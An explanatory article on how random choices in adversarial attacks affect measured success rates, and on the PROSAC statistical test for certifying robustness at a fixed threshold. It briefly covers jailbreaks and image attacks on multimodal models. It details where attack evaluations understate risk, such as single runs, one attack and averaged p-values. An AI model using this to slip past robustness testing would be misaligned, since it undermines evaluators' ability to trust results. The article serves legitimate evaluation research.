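# Randomness in adversarial attacks and claims of robustness at a fixed threshold

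## What an attack search measures and where chance enters

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model produce a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image classification, where adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it a truck, even though a person still sees a cat. The counterpart for language models is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model carries out a request it would normally refuse. Researchers search for such inputs with procedures called attacks, and treat the results as evidence of how robust a model is. Most attacks involve random choices, so two runs of the same attack on the same model can produce different results.

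An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a cat with a truck, which would prove nothing about the classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most a small number ε, called the perturbation budget. The distance is usually a norm of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

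The two norms allow quite different attacks, so a figure for one can't substitute for a figure for the other. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the budget for these images at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A pattern that shifts every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

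Two measures summarise an attack on a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested inputs on which the attack succeeds. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and the attack then causes it to misclassify 30 of those. Robust accuracy is 60%, and the ASR is 33% if the researchers attacked only the 90 images that the model originally classified correctly. Papers differ on whether they restrict the attack to such images.

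### Projected gradient descent on one image

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and 20 steps of size 2, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255.

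On a single image the attack goes as follows. It first adds a random offset between −8 and +8 to each of the 3,072 values. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label little probability. The gradient shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD ignores the size of the gradient and uses only its sign, moving every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss. Finally it projects: any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. With x′ for the current image, y for the correct label, η for the step size and Π for the projection, one step is

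x′ ← Π( x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

A value that was 120 in the original can range from 112 to 128. If the random offset puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive at the first two steps, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down. After 20 steps, the evaluator checks whether the model's label has changed.

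The random offset matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and the starting point determines which one the attack climbs. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the peaks lay far apart but their heights clustered closely, without outliers. One run is therefore a fair guide to the loss another run will reach, but a worse guide to whether that run will succeed. Success is binary, and on an image where the peaks sit close to the model's decision boundary, a small difference in loss determines the outcome.

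### Random search without gradients

PGD needs access to the model's internals. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced an attack that needs only the model's output scores and proposes changes at random throughout. Its ℓ∞ version starts from random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a square at a random position in the image and shifts the colours inside it by the full budget, up or down at random. It queries the model on the result and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search proceeds. Because the attack uses no gradients, it still works on many models with gradient masking, which misleads gradient-based searches.

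This method differs from adding random noise to an image because it keeps the changes that help. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the error rate was well below that of gradient attacks except at large budgets, where it came close. At a budget of 4/255, PGD with 20 steps caused errors on practically every ImageNet photograph that the model had classified correctly. A directed search can easily find failing inputs even when they are so rare that random sampling almost never does.

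### Four sources of chance

Chance affects a measured success rate through the test inputs, the attack's random seed, the model's output and the judge that decides what counts as a success.

Test inputs are a sample from a larger population. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, because attacking all of them would have taken too much computation. One of their models, a ResNet-18, had a robust accuracy of 25.31% on that sample. With 5,000 independent draws, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24.1% to 26.5%. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The ranking tests every submitted model on the same 5,000 images, so sampling error affects comparisons between models less than it affects a statement about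 one model's robustness on images in general.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one run. In *PROSAC*, a statistical test of robustness, Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024) write the attack as a function of the input, the label and a random object Z. For PGD, Z is the starting point; for Square Attack, it includes the positions of the squares. How much the seed matters depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each one works on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. When they repeated the whole evaluation with four seeds, the standard deviation for the ResNet-18 was 0.010 percentage points, or half an image out of 5,000. Here the draw of test images contributes about sixty times as much uncertainty as the seed. This result comes from a long and varied attack and does not carry over to one short run of PGD.

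Some models are themselves random. An ordinary image classifier always returns the same label for the same image, but some defences add noise to the input or the network, and language models usually draw each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can be refused on one try and answered on the next. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers. Croce and colleagues point out that the decisions of such classifiers may change between runs on the same input, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change too. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to first fix the model's randomness at one value and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. For models with random outputs, the evaluator also has to state an attempt budget N, the number of independent tries allowed per request. Under ASR@N, a request counts as a success for the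 attacker if any of the N tries works.

The judge hardly matters for images, where a program compares the predicted label with the correct one. This comparison assumes that the budget is too small to change what the picture shows. For a language model, the judge has to decide whether a free-form answer amounts to harmful help. Evaluators often use a second language model for this, which can be wrong and can give different verdicts on the same text.

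### What a success and a failure prove

A single success against a deterministic model is conclusive, because anyone given the altered image can run the model on it and measure its distance from the original. A failure shows only that one search, with one set of settings, did not find such an image.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. The model was the same, and the longer search found failures that the shorter one had missed. The difference between attacks was more drastic for their MNIST classifier, which recognises handwritten digits. PGD found no adversarial examples for it even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, a change large enough to alter which digit a person would see, but an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels showed that the network was much more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suspect that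 the network had learned filters that mask its gradients.

Evaluators want to know the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to Croce and colleagues, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Attacks give an upper bound on this share. Each new success lowers the estimate, but no number of failures can show that it has reached the true value. Empirical robustness, which is inferred from the failure of particular attacks, can therefore overstate the model's true robustness.

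Certified robustness gives a lower bound on the same share. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated error probability, that no change within the budget alters the prediction on a given input. Some statistical certificates themselves rely on random sampling. Unlike attacks, which can overstate a model's robustness, certificates often greatly understate it. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof usually covers a specific set of examples and does not extend to inputs the model receives later.

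### Restarts and the per-input success probability

The obvious remedy for an unlucky starting point is to try again. A restart is a new run of the same attack on the same input from a new random starting point, and the input counts as broken if any run succeeds. Let p_i be the per-input success probability, the chance that one random run succeeds on input i. One run fails with probability 1 − p_i. If the runs are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p_i)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

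1 − (1 − p_i)^K

With p_i = 0.1, one run succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten restarts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds more than 99% of the time.

The formula applies to each input separately, and putting an average success rate into it gives wrong answers. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack, 93.2% after one 40-step run of PGD and 90.4% after 20 restarts. The single run broke about 5.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If the chance had been 5.7% for every image, 20 restarts would have broken about 69% of them, but they broke 8.5%. Most of the images must have had a p_i close to 0 or close to 1, with a small group in between for which the result depended on the seed. Because of that group, one run overstated robust accuracy by at least 2.8 points.

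Failed restarts are also limited evidence that an image is robust. If 100 independent runs all fail on an image, p_i could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example for plain random testing, in which a system that fails once in a billion trials has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million. Even if p_i is exactly zero for one attack, a different attack may find an adversarial input immediately.

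### Testing a model against a threshold

A safety requirement usually sets a limit, for instance that an attack should succeed on at most 10% of inputs. The limit applies to what Liu and colleagues call adversarial risk, the probability that a given attack turns a correct prediction on a randomly drawn input into a wrong one. This is the average of p_i over the population of inputs, counting p_i as zero where the model was already wrong. Adversarial risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, which is the probability that a failing input exists within the budget, and it may be far smaller.

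To test the limit, evaluators start by assuming that the model is unsafe, meaning that its adversarial risk exceeds the risk threshold α. They then compute a p-value from the data, and they reject that assumption and pass the model if the p-value is no higher than an error level ζ that they chose beforehand. The p-value is defined so that, whatever ζ they choose, an unsafe model passes with probability at most ζ.

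Suppose that α is 10%, ζ is 5%, and the evaluators attack 200 randomly drawn images once each, with a fresh seed for every image. If the attack breaks 12 of them, the p-value is about 0.03, because a model with a risk of exactly 10% would have 12 or fewer broken images only about 3% of the time. This is below ζ, so the model passes. With 13 broken images, the p-value is just under 0.06 and the model fails, so the seed used on one borderline image can decide whether the model passes.

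Such a test can pass an unsafe model (a false pass) or fail a model whose true risk is below α (a false fail). ζ caps only the probability of a false pass. A model with a true risk of 8% would fail the 200-image test about 82% of the time, but with 2,000 images it would fail only about 8% of the time. Small test sets therefore often fail models whose risk is only moderately below the threshold, though the cap on false passes is the same at both sizes.

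A complete threshold claim might state that, against 20-step PGD with ten restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the model's adversarial risk on images like those in CIFAR-10 is at most 10%, by a test with an error level of 5%. The claim needs to specify the budget and its norm because, as Liu and colleagues note, nobody can control the risk from an attacker who can choose any budget. It needs to specify the attack and the number of restarts because ten restarts measure a different, higher risk than one. It also needs an acceptable risk, so that the model can pass or fail, and an error level, so that readers can tell how easily an unsafe model could have passed by luck.

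## PROSAC: a statistical test of whether an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time

PROSAC (Provably Safe Certification) tests a threshold claim of this kind. The 200-image test described above covers an attack with one choice of settings, but a real attacker can choose others, such as more steps or a larger step size. PROSAC therefore covers a list of settings, and a model passes only if the attack stays below the risk threshold with every one. Liu and colleagues presented the idea at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and posted a fuller preprint in February 2024. They published a revised version at the AAAI conference in April 2025, with Chen Feng as first author.

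### (α, ζ)-safety

The evaluators first fix the model, the attack, the norm and the perturbation budget ε. The attacker still chooses the attack's hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the number of steps. Let λ stand for one combination of settings and Λ for the finite list of combinations open to the attacker. R(λ) is the adversarial risk under λ, averaged over both the images and the attack's random choices. The maximum adversarial risk is the largest of these:

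R* = max R(λ) over all λ in Λ

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that R* > α, meaning that at least one combination of settings has a risk above the threshold. Liu and colleagues call a model (α, ζ)-safe if the probability of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true is at most ζ. They set α to 0.10 and ζ to 0.05, so the test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that some listed version of the attack breaks more than 10% of the time.

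This definition describes the test, not the model. Liu and colleagues also offer a looser reading, that the model's maximum risk is below α with a probability higher than 1 − ζ, but this does not follow from the definition. ζ limits how often unsafe models pass, but the share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe models are tested. Suppose evaluators test 90 unsafe models and 10 safe ones. At ζ = 0.05, four or five of the unsafe models could pass. If half of the safe ones also pass, nearly half of the models that pass would be unsafe.

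### From a count of broken images to a p-value

To test one combination λ, the evaluators draw n labelled images at random, independently of the training data, and attack each image once with fresh random choices. With k broken images, the measured success rate is R̂ = k/n. Liu and colleagues convert this rate into a p-value with the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) assembled from two older inequalities in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*:

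p = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }

h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The formula takes the smaller of two upper bounds, Hoeffding's and Bentkus's, on the probability of seeing a success rate this low when the true risk is α. In the Hoeffding bound, h measures how far the observed rate is from the threshold. In the Bentkus bound, Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent tries that each succeed with probability α, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

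If an attack breaks 80 of 1,000 images, h(0.08, 0.10) is about 0.00237 and the Hoeffding term is exp(−2.37), or 0.094. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 10% would break 80 or fewer images about 1.8% of the time, and multiplying by e gives a Bentkus term of 0.048. The p-value is the smaller of the two terms, 0.048, which is just below ζ, so the model passes. With 81 broken images, the terms are 0.119 and 0.063, both above ζ, so the model fails.

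| Broken images out of 1,000 | p-value | Verdict at ζ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.002 | pass |
| 75 | 0.010 | pass |
| 80 | 0.048 | pass |
| 81 | 0.063 | fail |
| 85 | 0.165 | fail |
| 90 | 0.43 | fail |
| 100 or more | 1 | fail |

In practice, a test "at 10%" therefore checks whether the measured rate is at most 8%. Part of that margin is unavoidable with 1,000 images, and part comes from the formula. Bentkus's inequality includes the factor e because it covers any loss between 0 and 1, such as partial credit. An attack on one image either succeeds or fails, and for such losses Bates and colleagues say that evaluators should always use the exact binomial result, which has no factor e. The exact p-value is 0.049 with 84 broken images and 0.061 with 85, so the attack could break four more images and the model would still pass.

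A cruder formula, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²), lowers the limit for passing to 61 broken images. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it as the easiest choice when the measured rate R̂ is below α. A model with 70 broken images would fail by this formula but pass by the other two, although all three limit false passes to 5%.

### The missing cap

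The term min(R̂, α) in the Hoeffding half caps the measured success rate at the threshold. Bates and colleagues state the underlying inequality only for measured rates below the true risk, so it provides no evidence of safety once the measured rate exceeds α. The cap makes h zero for all such rates, so the Hoeffding half equals 1. The cap appears in the 2024 preprint, in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) and in *Performative Risk Control* (2025).

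The AAAI version leaves out the cap. Because h grows with distance from the threshold in either direction, the printed formula gives a small p-value for a very unsafe model as well as for a very safe one. With 125 broken images out of 1,000 it gives 0.039, and with 150 it gives about 0.000005, so anyone who programmed the test from the printed formula would certify both models. The omission is probably a misprint, since Liu and colleagues report p-values that generally rise with the budget, and the uncapped formula would have made them fall sharply at large budgets.

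### Covering every setting of the attack

Liu and colleagues compute p(λ) for each combination of settings λ and base the verdict on the largest value, p*. If the model is unsafe, some combination has a risk above α, and its p-value is at or below ζ with probability at most ζ. Since p* is at least as large as that p-value, p* is also at or below ζ with probability at most ζ.

PROSAC needs no correction for the number of attack settings it tests, although testing many hypotheses usually requires one. In *Learn then Test*, a developer tests many settings of their own model to find a safe one. This requires a correction because, with enough candidates, one will look safe by luck. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the error level by the number of candidates, so each of 100 candidates would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less. In PROSAC, extra settings make a lucky pass less likely, because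 each is another chance for the attack to break more than 80 images.

The difficulty is cost. Trying 100 combinations on 1,000 images takes 100,000 attacks. Liu and colleagues instead look for the worst combination with GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. For every λ it supplies a predicted p-value μ(λ) and an uncertainty σ(λ), on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Each round has three steps:

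1. Choose the λ with the largest μ(λ) + βσ(λ). A large β favours settings about which little is known, and a small β favours settings that already look dangerous.
2. Run the attack with that λ on all the images and compute the p-value.
3. Update μ and σ with the result.

After T rounds the algorithm returns the average of the T p-values. That is a strange estimate of a maximum, because an average can't exceed the largest of its values. If three rounds gave 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, the average would be 0.043 and the model would pass, although the setting with 0.10 should fail it. To compensate, Liu and colleagues compare the average with a stricter level:

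ζ′ = ζ − O( B√(γ_T/T) + √(γ_T(γ_T + log(1/δ))/T) ) − δ

B is a limit on how sharply the p-value can vary between settings, γ_T is the most information T rounds could give about the function, and δ is the probability that the guarantee on the search fails. The middle term is an upper bound on how far the average falls short of p*, and it shrinks as T grows.

Nobody can compute ζ′ from this expression, because the O leaves a constant factor unspecified. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves a bound of the same form, also only up to a constant. A rough calculation suggests that the correction is substantial. If the hidden constant, B and γ_T are all 1 and δ is 0.01, ζ′ rises above zero only after about 7,100 rounds, each of them an attack on the full set of images. Since γ_T grows with the number of rounds, the real requirement would be higher. Trying all 100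 combinations takes 100 rounds and needs no correction.

Liu and colleagues also departed from the theorem when they ran the search. Chowdhury and Gopalan assume that B is known, and their β starts above B and grows over the rounds. Liu and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, B can't be smaller than the largest p-value, so 0.1 is too small whenever some setting has a p-value above 0.1, and those are the settings the search has to find. The plots in the 2024 preprint also compare the estimates with ζ = 0.05 instead of ζ′. The resulting verdicts may well be right, but the proof doesn't cover them.

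Some evidence suggests that the GP-UCB search works in practice. For the AAAI version, Liu and colleagues compared it with a full search over 100 combinations of two settings, using a ResNet-18 and GenAttack, which alters images with a genetic algorithm. They ran each combination five times and computed a p-value from its average success rate. After enough rounds, GP-UCB consistently gave a higher p-value than the highest one from the full search, which Liu and colleagues regard as extra caution.

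An average of p-values from the grid could not exceed the grid's maximum if both methods used the same attack outcomes, so the excess probably comes from the randomness of the attack. Averaging the p-values of separate runs, rather than computing one p-value from their average success rate, is enough to produce it. Suppose two runs with the same settings break 75 and 85 of 1,000 images. The average success rate is 8%, which gives a p-value of 0.048, and the model passes. The separate p-values are 0.010 and 0.165, which average 0.088, and the model fails. The comparison is reassuring about this model and attack, but it does not show that GP-UCB is conservative in general.

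### Results for image classifiers

In the 2023 workshop version, Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers against AutoAttack, Square Attack and an attack based on natural evolution strategies. The last of these estimates the gradient by querying the model on random variations of the image. Vision transformers (ViTs), which can relate distant parts of an image directly, were generally more robust than ResNets, which build their predictions from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

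For the AAAI version, Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. Three were ResNets and three were ViTs, each in small, medium and large sizes. The other three, two ResNets and a ViT, had gone through adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. Two of the attacks, PGD and a variant with momentum, used the model's gradients, while GenAttack and BanditAttack used only its outputs. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget, and PGD was also run with an ℓ2 budget.

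In these tests, larger models were safer than smaller ones in both families, ViTs were again safer than ResNets, and adversarial training generally helped. Attacks with access to gradients did more damage, even at lower budgets. Liu and colleagues call the result on model size counterintuitive because they had expected that larger models, which can overfit, might be easier to fool.

These rankings order models by the attack's success rate, because the p-value depends only on that rate when the number of images is fixed. The p-value also exaggerates small differences near the threshold. If the attack succeeds on 79 images for one model and 81 for another, the p-values are 0.036 and 0.063, so the first model passes the test and the second fails. Yet the difference between them is too small to detect on a new set of images. The p-value also hides large differences, since it is 1 whether the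 attack succeeds on 100 images or 900.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison with adversarially trained models. Adversarial risk counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a less accurate model has fewer images to lose. A model that is right on 800 of 1,000 images passes if it loses 80, or 10% of them. A model that is right on only 500 also passes if it loses 80, which is 16% of them. A classifier that gives every photograph the same label is right on about one ImageNet image in a thousand, so it passes at any budget. Liu and colleagues note that adversarial training made their models considerably less accurate and that users have to weigh this against the gain in robustness. Some of the improvement in p-value may come from the loss of accuracy.

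### Average risk and best-of-K risk

R(λ) averages over the attack's seeds, but an attacker can run the attack repeatedly and keep the best result. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 images have a per-input success probability p_i of 0.5 and the attack never breaks the others. The average risk is 7.5%, so the model is below the threshold by PROSAC's definition. A single run breaks about 75 images, which gives a p-value of 0.010, and the model passes the test in about 82% of runs on these images.

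If the attacker restarts ten times, each of the 150 images breaks with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the attacker breaks about 15% of all images. The p-value for that result is 1. A different model might have a p_i of 1 on 75 images and a p_i of 0 on the rest. Its average risk is also 7.5%, so we can't distinguish the two models with one run per image, but ten restarts would still break only 75 of the second model's images.

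Averaging over seeds, as Liu and colleagues did for GenAttack, estimates the average risk more precisely and makes the pass more certain. In the example with 150 borderline images, the average of ten runs would pass more than 99% of the time. The evaluators could get the higher figure from the same ten runs by counting an image as broken if any run broke it. They could also include the number of restarts among the settings in Λ, so that R* would cover the best of K runs for the largest K on the list. Neither change affects the mathematics of the test.

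R* can also understate the risk from an attacker who uses different settings on different images, because it measures the risk when the single worst combination of settings is applied to every image. Suppose two combinations each break 80 images, with no image broken by both. Both p-values are 0.048, so p* is 0.048 and the model passes. An attacker who tries both combinations on every image breaks 160 images.

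Bates and colleagues sketch a stricter alternative, the worst-case risk, which takes the worst change within the budget for each image and then averages over images. Their statistical guarantee would apply to it without modification, but they acknowledge that computing the worst change for each image would require computational innovations. PROSAC avoids this computation by using whatever change the attack finds, so its certificate holds only for the attack that the evaluators ran. A model with gradient masking could pass under PGD and fail badly under Square Attack.

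Public descriptions of the method have stated this limit less carefully. In a 2025 AIhub interview, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks*, Feng says PROSAC certifies that a model can withstand "any kind of attack, not just a few specific ones". The theorem covers only one attack, in one norm, at one budget, for the settings on a finite list. Feng also says that attackers can vary the amount of distortion and that the search has to cover this, but the theorem holds the amount fixed.

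### False fails as the price of caution

Like the 200-image test, PROSAC caps only false passes. For a single combination of settings and 1,000 images, the chance of passing depends on the true risk as follows:

| True adversarial risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 6% | over 99% |
| 7% | 90% |
| 8% | 53% |
| 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.8% |

A model with a risk of 9% meets the requirement but still fails the test 85% of the time. Taking the maximum over many settings lowers its chance of passing further, because the model has to stay at or below 80 broken images in every setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be over-conservative, but argue that caution need not be a drawback while this kind of certification is still new.

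This is reasonable for a safety test, since deploying an unsafe model is usually worse than testing a safe one again. But the reply concerns only the statistical margin. The omission of restarts, the choice of a single attack and the average that GP-UCB returns all make it easier for a model to pass, and a strict formula for the p-value doesn't make up for them. In the example with 150 borderline images, the attacker's success rate after ten restarts is nearly twice the test's limit.

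The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula is also stricter than it needs to be. It passes a model with a true risk of exactly 10% only 1.8% of the time, although the evaluators agreed to accept 5%. The exact binomial test passes such a model almost 5% of the time. On the same 1,000 images and with the same limit on false passes, it would fail a model with a true risk of 8% about 30% of the time, compared with 47% for the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula.

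## Why measured success rates and p-values can fall as the perturbation budget grows

PROSAC's guarantee covers one perturbation budget at a time, but evaluators usually want to know how robust a model is at several. They therefore run a budget sweep, repeating the attack at each budget, and plot the success rate against the budget ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend this curve as a check on any evaluation, and Liu and colleagues similarly plot PROSAC's p-value against the budget.

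A larger perturbation budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so worst-case risk never decreases as the budget grows. Measured success rates and p-values can still decrease, so a model can fail a robustness test at one budget and pass at a larger one.

### Worst-case risk cannot fall

Let S(x, ε) be the set of images within distance ε of an image x. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every image in S(x, ε₁) is also in S(x, ε₂), so the sets are nested. Suppose the model classifies x correctly but misclassifies some altered image x′ in the smaller set. The same x′ lies in the larger set, so x counts as a failing input at ε₂ too. As the budget grows, images can join the list of failing inputs but can never leave it. Averaging over images keeps the order, so with W(ε) for the worst-case risk,

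W(ε₁) ≤ W(ε₂) whenever ε₁ < ε₂

The argument works for any norm and any population of images, but it assumes a deterministic model, because a randomized model might classify x′ correctly the second time.

We also know both ends of the curve. At a budget of zero the attacker can change nothing, so the risk is zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. If measured accuracy is still high at this budget, the attack is faulty.

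The proof depends on carrying x′ over from the smaller set to the larger one, but an ordinary sweep doesn't do this. The attack at ε₂ starts again from the original image, so it may end somewhere else and not find x′ again.

### A sweep with 40 borderline images

Suppose evaluators attack 1,000 images once at each of two budgets, using fresh random seeds. At the smaller budget, the attack always succeeds on 60 images, succeeds with probability 0.5 on 40, and never succeeds on the rest. At the larger budget, it always succeeds on 61 and succeeds with probability 0.5 on 40. The expected success rate rises from 8.0% to 8.1%.

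The number of successful attacks at the smaller budget is 60 plus the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. At the larger budget it is 61 plus the number of heads in 40 new tosses. The count falls if the first 40 tosses give at least two more heads than the new 40. This is as likely as getting 42 or more heads in 80 tosses, so the measured success rate falls in about 37% of sweeps.

PROSAC's pass mark for 1,000 images at a 10% risk threshold is 80 broken images. The two budgets then give these verdicts:

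| Smaller budget | Larger budget | Share of sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 24.6% |
| pass | fail | 31.7% |
| fail | fail | 24.6% |
| fail | pass | 19.1% |

In almost one in five sweeps, the model fails the test at the smaller budget and passes it at the larger one, even though the attack and the test both work correctly.

Carlini and colleagues advise that if the success rate ever falls as the budget grows, "the attack is likely flawed". This is too strict for an attack with random choices, because small drops can happen by chance. In this example, a drop of two or three images would be no evidence of a fault, but a drop of ten or more would be good evidence, since it happens in only about 1% of sweeps. Evaluators can find out what size of drop is normal by repeating the attack at one budget with several seeds.

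A plot of p-values exaggerates small drops in the number of broken images near the risk threshold, just as it exaggerates small differences between models. If the attack breaks 85 images at one budget and 80 at the next, the p-value falls from 0.165 to 0.048 and the verdict changes. The p-value falls only when the count falls, so it doesn't create additional reversals.

### How a fixed attack gets worse in a larger region

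In the example, each borderline image had the same chance of breaking at both budgets. That chance can also fall as the budget grows, because an attack with fixed settings may search a larger region less thoroughly.

The clearest case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget. If a model mislabels an image only when one colour value rises by 5 or 6 units out of 255, FGSM can succeed with a budget of 6. With a budget of 8, it raises the value by 8 and misses the error, so the image is counted as robust.

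*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) tested attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, at budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. The success rate of FGSM fell at large budgets, while attacks that took many small steps soon reached 100% as the budget grew. The paper attributes the fall to FGSM treating the decision boundary as if it were straight, which is a poor approximation over long distances. This version of FGSM makes no random choices, so repeating it with other seeds would give the same curve.

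Attacks with many steps have a related problem if the number and size of their steps stay fixed as the budget grows. Twenty steps of size 2 can move a colour value by at most 40. This is enough to cross the whole permitted range at a budget of 8, which is 16 wide. At a budget of 64, a value that starts at −60 needs 62 steps to reach the opposite edge, so a 20-step attack can reach only part of the range. Carlini and colleagues give the rule that the number of steps needed is proportional to the distortion allowed and inversely proportional to the step size.

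*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for network security data, found that PGD with a fixed step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM, although PGD is supposed to refine it. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The study recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. This is the smallest step size that lets an attack starting from the original input reach the edge of the permitted range, and larger steps often do better. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from the full budget down to 1/75 of it, using 150 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A tenth of the budget worked best on average for the ℓ∞ norm, and a quarter worked best or nearly best for the ℓ2 norm.

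Running too few iterations can distort a result far more than an unlucky seed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept the ℓ2 budget at 0.25 and lengthened PGD from 10 steps to 200. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16. Across 42 models, this share after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with how much it fell later (−0.006). An evaluator therefore can't tell from a short attack's success rate whether the attack has run long enough. If 10 steps are nearly enough at one budget and far too few at the next, the measured success rate can level off or fall while the worst-case risk rises.

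Some images are also harder to attack than others at the same budget. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used exact checks to find which failures PGD missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest failing change was small, but its success rate dropped sharply when that change was almost as large as the budget. Each increase in the budget makes more images vulnerable, and their smallest failing changes are close to the new budget. PGD is more likely to miss these images, so they add less to the measured success rate than to the worst-case risk.

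### What published sweeps show

Most published curves rise with the budget, usually by much more than chance variation could hide. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks that don't use gradients from the target model, the success rate of one attack climbed from 27% at a budget of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which introduced that attack, another attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES) succeeded on 48.2%, 74.8% and 80.3% of ImageNet images at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The paper warns that the settings of such attacks can be sensitive to the budget, and it reports a search for new settings for one of the competing attacks. Success rates are less likely to fall when the attack is tuned at each budget than when its settings are fixed.

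Current multimodal models show the same pattern. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered images to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On 100 image pairs, the average success rate was 4.0% at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Neighbouring budgets differ by at least 20 points, so random variation in the search is very unlikely to reverse their order.

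Other curves are nearly flat. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) attacked medical imaging models at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Attacks with full access to the model had success rates between 93.1% and 94.1% on convolutional networks across that range. The paper concludes that success is largely independent of the perturbation size. A simpler reading is that the smallest budget was already too large. If the evaluators count only images that the model first classified correctly, the success rate must be zero at a budget of zero, so nearly all of the rise would have happened below 2/255. This explains less about the attacks without access to the model, which stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on the same networks and had room to improve. Gradient masking can also flatten a curve.

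Small reversals are likely on curves as flat as these, but they don't affect the verdict at a 10% threshold. They can change a pass or fail verdict only if the curve is flat near the threshold.

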